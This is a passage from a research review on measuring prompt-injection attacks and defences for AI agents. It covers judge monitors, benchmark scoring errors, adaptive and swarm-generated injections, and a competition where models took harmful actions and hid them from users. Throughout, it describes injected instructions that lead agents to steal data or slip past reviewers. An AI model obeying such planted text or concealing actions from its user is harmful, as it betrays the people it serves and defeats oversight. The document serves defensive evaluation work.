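The two vendors' judges differ in how well they can trace a command to its source. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer typically receives relevant tool results and can look up missing context without changing anything. It can therefore trace a command to the file that led to it, but it may also receive an attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Anthropic's judge receives no tool results, so an attacker's text can't reach it that way, but it can't trace the command either.

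A harness could avoid this choice by giving the judge a provenance label without the text. Anthropic's harness now gives the judge similar information about destinations, such as whether a repository that will receive code is public, private or trusted. After Anthropic added more context of this kind, the judge's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The tests used synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had seen while improving the judge.

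A source label can't always distinguish legitimate setup notes from malicious ones, because both come from outside. In the 0DIN attack, a monitor that treated everything in the notes as untrusted would have blocked the whole installation. To block only the harmful step, it would also have had to inspect the setup script.

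## How far the measurements can be trusted

A success or detection rate can look plausible and still be badly wrong. In September 2026, Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found that most of its attack texts never reached the agent and that its scoring counted ordinary work as successful attacks. Researchers have found similar errors in other tests. Even a correctly measured rate depends on which attacks are in the test and on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence.

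### An audit of one benchmark

The benchmark's software inserted an attack text only if a description field in the test matched one of four fixed phrases. If none matched, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. For example, if one of the phrases were "email inbox", a test that described its data source as "the user's inbox" would run without its attack text. The software failed to insert 39 of the 43 attacks (91 percent), but the benchmark still counted each run as an attack trial. In those runs, the agent read default content that contained one crude injection, so the benchmark was mostly repeating a single attack.

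The scoring was also flawed, because it recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent used it for. For example, a user asks an agent to check that the vendors on a list are in a company database, and the list contains hidden instructions to retrieve the vendors' bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores those instructions still has to query the database, so the benchmark would count it as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs and also required the tool call's inputs to match the attacker's aim, the success rate fell from 21.7 to 1.2 percent, or from 56 runs to three.

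The benchmark also counted failures against defences that hadn't caused them. If a user asks for a summary of a file that is missing from the test environment, the agent will fail with or without a defence, but the benchmark recorded a false rejection. Correcting this lowered the false rejection rate from 10.3 to 6.7 percent. One model, gemma4:12b, had a reported rate of 100 percent, supposedly because it couldn't use tools, but it used them correctly in all ten of Shaw's simple checks.

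These errors were hard to find because the benchmark saved only overall percentages, with no record of each tool call to show what the agents had done.

The largest correction was for llama3.1:8b, a small open model whose reported attack success rate fell from 62.8 percent to zero across 43 attacks. The model opened the content containing the attack in 41 cases and completed the user's task in 72 percent, so it wasn't simply failing to act. However, the correction also replaced the original attacks, which mostly used one crude text, with 43 subtler ones. The model might still follow the crude text, and Shaw warns against treating the zero as proof of safety.

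### The corrected defence results

Shaw then tested gpt-5.6-terra, a leading OpenAI model, on the 43 attacks and 52 harmless tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Defence | Method | Successful attacks | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| TypeChecker | Fixed rules for the inputs to each call | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
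| CapabilityRouter | Offers only the tools the request needs | 0 of 43 (0%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| LLMJudge | A second model compares each call with the request | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |

CapabilityRouter stopped the only attack that had succeeded. LLMJudge didn't stop it, and blocked 6 percent of legitimate tool calls. Those blocked calls are good evidence that LLMJudge interfered with legitimate work, but the difference in completed tasks is only two out of 52, which could be chance. The false rejection rate is also 7.7 percent with no defence in place to reject calls, so some of the failures it counts must have other causes.

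Forty-three attacks are too few to rank the defences. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 0.4 to 12.1 percent if one attack succeeds and 0 to 8.2 percent if none do. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall from 60 to 35 percent would take 62 attacks per defence. By the same method, distinguishing a true rate of 2.3 percent from zero would take about 330.

The results also don't refute the high success rates in studies of staged attacks. Shaw excluded supply-chain attacks, poisoned tool descriptions and attacks that carry over between sessions. The agent had five tools for email, files and a database, and couldn't install a skill or register a server. The audit does give a reason to check how other studies count success. Liu and colleagues' trials of prose-only skills used a sound measure, counting a theft only when the secrets arrived at the researchers'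 server. ClawTrojan relies on a language model's verdict, which adds to its other limits.

### Similar errors in other tests

Shaw examined one benchmark and left a wider survey to future work, but independent evidence suggests that the problem is broader. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When they let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.25 percent.

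AgentDojo also had errors. Some of its attack texts overwrote information that the task required, such as the amount on a bill the agent was supposed to pay. No agent could complete such a task, even if it ignored the attack. In another task, the scoring failed an agent that sent the correct message plus an extra one. Fixing such errors raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9 to 72.2 percent. Published AgentDojo figures may therefore make agents look less useful under attack than they are.

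A defence can also look better than it is when the attack text doesn't reach the agent. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, the design that fixes the agent's plan in advance. But in many runs CaMeL never reached the attack text, because it works through tasks differently from the agent the researchers had used to decide where to put that text. CaMeL also completed none of the command-line tasks when there was no attack, and an agent that gets so little done gives an attacker few opportunities.

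*MobileProbe* (2026) measures this effect for agents that operate phones. When researchers chose the location of an attack for one agent and reused it for another, the second agent missed the attack in 10.8 to 15.7 percent of runs. Choosing the location based on each agent's own behaviour cut this to between 3.6 and 6.0 percent.

### How the choice of samples changes a ranking

Detection rates for malicious skills have a further weakness, which remains even if every label is correct. Most of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench are generated, so Guo and colleagues also calculated each scanner's recall on the 703 real ones alone:

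| Scanner | All malicious skills | Real skills only |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |

VirusTotal gains 66 percentage points and overtakes AI-Infra-Guard. Guo and colleagues write that Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal lead on the real skills, but their detailed results imply that Sentry's full mode caught at least 92 percent. VirusTotal therefore ranks third at best, which is still a large rise from ninth of 12.

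The change comes from the mix of attacks. Overall recall is a weighted average,

recall = Σ w_b r_b,

where w_b is the share of skills with harmful behaviour b and r_b is the scanner's recall on those skills. Malware delivery accounts for 86.6 percent of the real skills, and VirusTotal caught 99.3 percent of that group. This one behaviour contributes 86 of its 87.9 points. It caught only 9.1 percent of the skills that steal credentials and 16.7 percent of those that send out other data. If malware delivery fell to half of all attacks and VirusTotal's recall on each group stayed the same, its overall recall would be about 57 percent.

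Guo and colleagues consider the ranking on real skills misleading. That ranking is still a reasonable guide to campaigns like those already found, though antivirus companies may have added signatures once those campaigns became public. The full benchmark is a better guide to the range of possible attacks, but its mix of attacks isn't natural either, because the researchers aimed to cover 108 combinations of attack features about equally. The real set contains no harmless skills, so it can't show false positive rates.

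### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of defences use fixed attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how researchers can develop attack texts against an undefended model and then reuse them with the defence switched on. An adaptive attacker instead revises the text to get past the defence.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against adaptive attacks, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and extra training. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50 percent. On one of the two agents, ordinary attacks had succeeded only 9 percent of the time with no defence. But both agents used small, old models, and the attacker had full access to the models' internal workings, which someone attacking a commercial model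 would lack.

A public competition gave human attackers a similar chance to experiment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

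Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 200 of them, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The overall rate also depends on which attempts are counted, since the 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

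Newer models are more resistant, but stronger attackers can still get through. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had groups of AI agents search for injections in 100 synthetic scenarios. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these are the shares of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

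| Model under attack | Up to 150 attempts | Up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the attackers were three older Gemini models. Its score fell to 87 percent only because the attacker improved, so a defence can become less reliable over time even if nobody changes it.

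The researchers switched off the product's other defences, so these figures don't estimate the risk to Gemini users. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. The attacker's goals in the main test were also harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to log a blood pressure reading. As in a staged attack, the requested action looks innocent by itself, but here it has nothing to do with the user's request, which should make it easier to recognise as foreign.

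Wang and colleagues generated 183 attacks to test models and defences, and an attacker model revised the text of each attack for up to 12 rounds. On tasks involving everyday apps, half of the attacks succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent. Marking outside text as data cut the success rate to 25.0 percent and barely affected harmless tasks. With MELON, which reruns each step without the user's request, 35.4 percent of attacks succeeded, and the score on harmless tasks fell from 82.5 to 65.1 percent. No defence combined strong security with strong performance on harmless tasks. The attacks also succeeded more than 20 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

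None of these four studies used staged attacks. STAC's attackers did adapt a chain of steps, but they were malicious users who could reply to the agent. It is still unknown how well defences such as DASGuard would work against an adaptive staged injection.

### What a sound test of staged attacks needs

A sound test has to confirm that the agent read the attacker's text. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) separately measures how often the agent opens the file containing the attack and how often it then carries out the attack. A success rate of 30 percent could mean that the agent opened the file in every run and obeyed in 30 percent of them, or that it opened the file in half the runs and obeyed in 60 percent of those. In the second case, the agent is twice as likely to obey an attack it reads.

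Staged attacks make the success rate harder to measure, because a later text may reach the agent only if an earlier step succeeds. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 40 never reach their final stage. If a fault in the test caused those 40 failures, they should be left out, and the success rate is 10 in 60, or 17 percent. If the defence stopped them, they count as successes for the defence, and the rate is 10 percent. Testers therefore need to record why each attack ended.

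Success should depend on what the attack did. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, counts data as stolen only when it appears in a network log on the attacker's side. It scores warnings separately, so an agent that avoids an attack by accident gets no credit for noticing it. For a registration attack, researchers would also have to start a new session and check whether the saved instruction takes effect. As a control, Wang and colleagues run each task without the attack text and discard the attack if the supposed sign of success still appears. This control would have exposed many of the scoring errors that Shaw found.

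The harmless tasks should include outside instructions that the user would want the agent to follow, such as a project's genuine setup notes. ClawTrojan has none. Wang and colleagues suggest telling such instructions from attacks by asking what whoever wrote the text has the authority to decide. For example, a merchant may set a product's price but may not change the delivery address for a customer's order. The test also needs enough harmless tasks. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 300 independent tasks to show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 percent.

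The attacker should know how the defence works and be able to revise the whole chain of steps. Researchers should report the number of attempts and the attacker model with the result, because Gemini 4 Argon's score depended heavily on both.

Finally, people with no stake in the defence should design the attacks. Tan and colleagues built both ClawTrojan and DASGuard, and Shaw both wrote the corrected test and implemented the defences in it. Shaw is releasing the software but withholding the full set of attacks until a later version of the paper, which limits outside checks for now. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was more independent. AI companies helped to fund it and design the scenarios, but members of the public wrote the attacks without knowing which model they were attacking.
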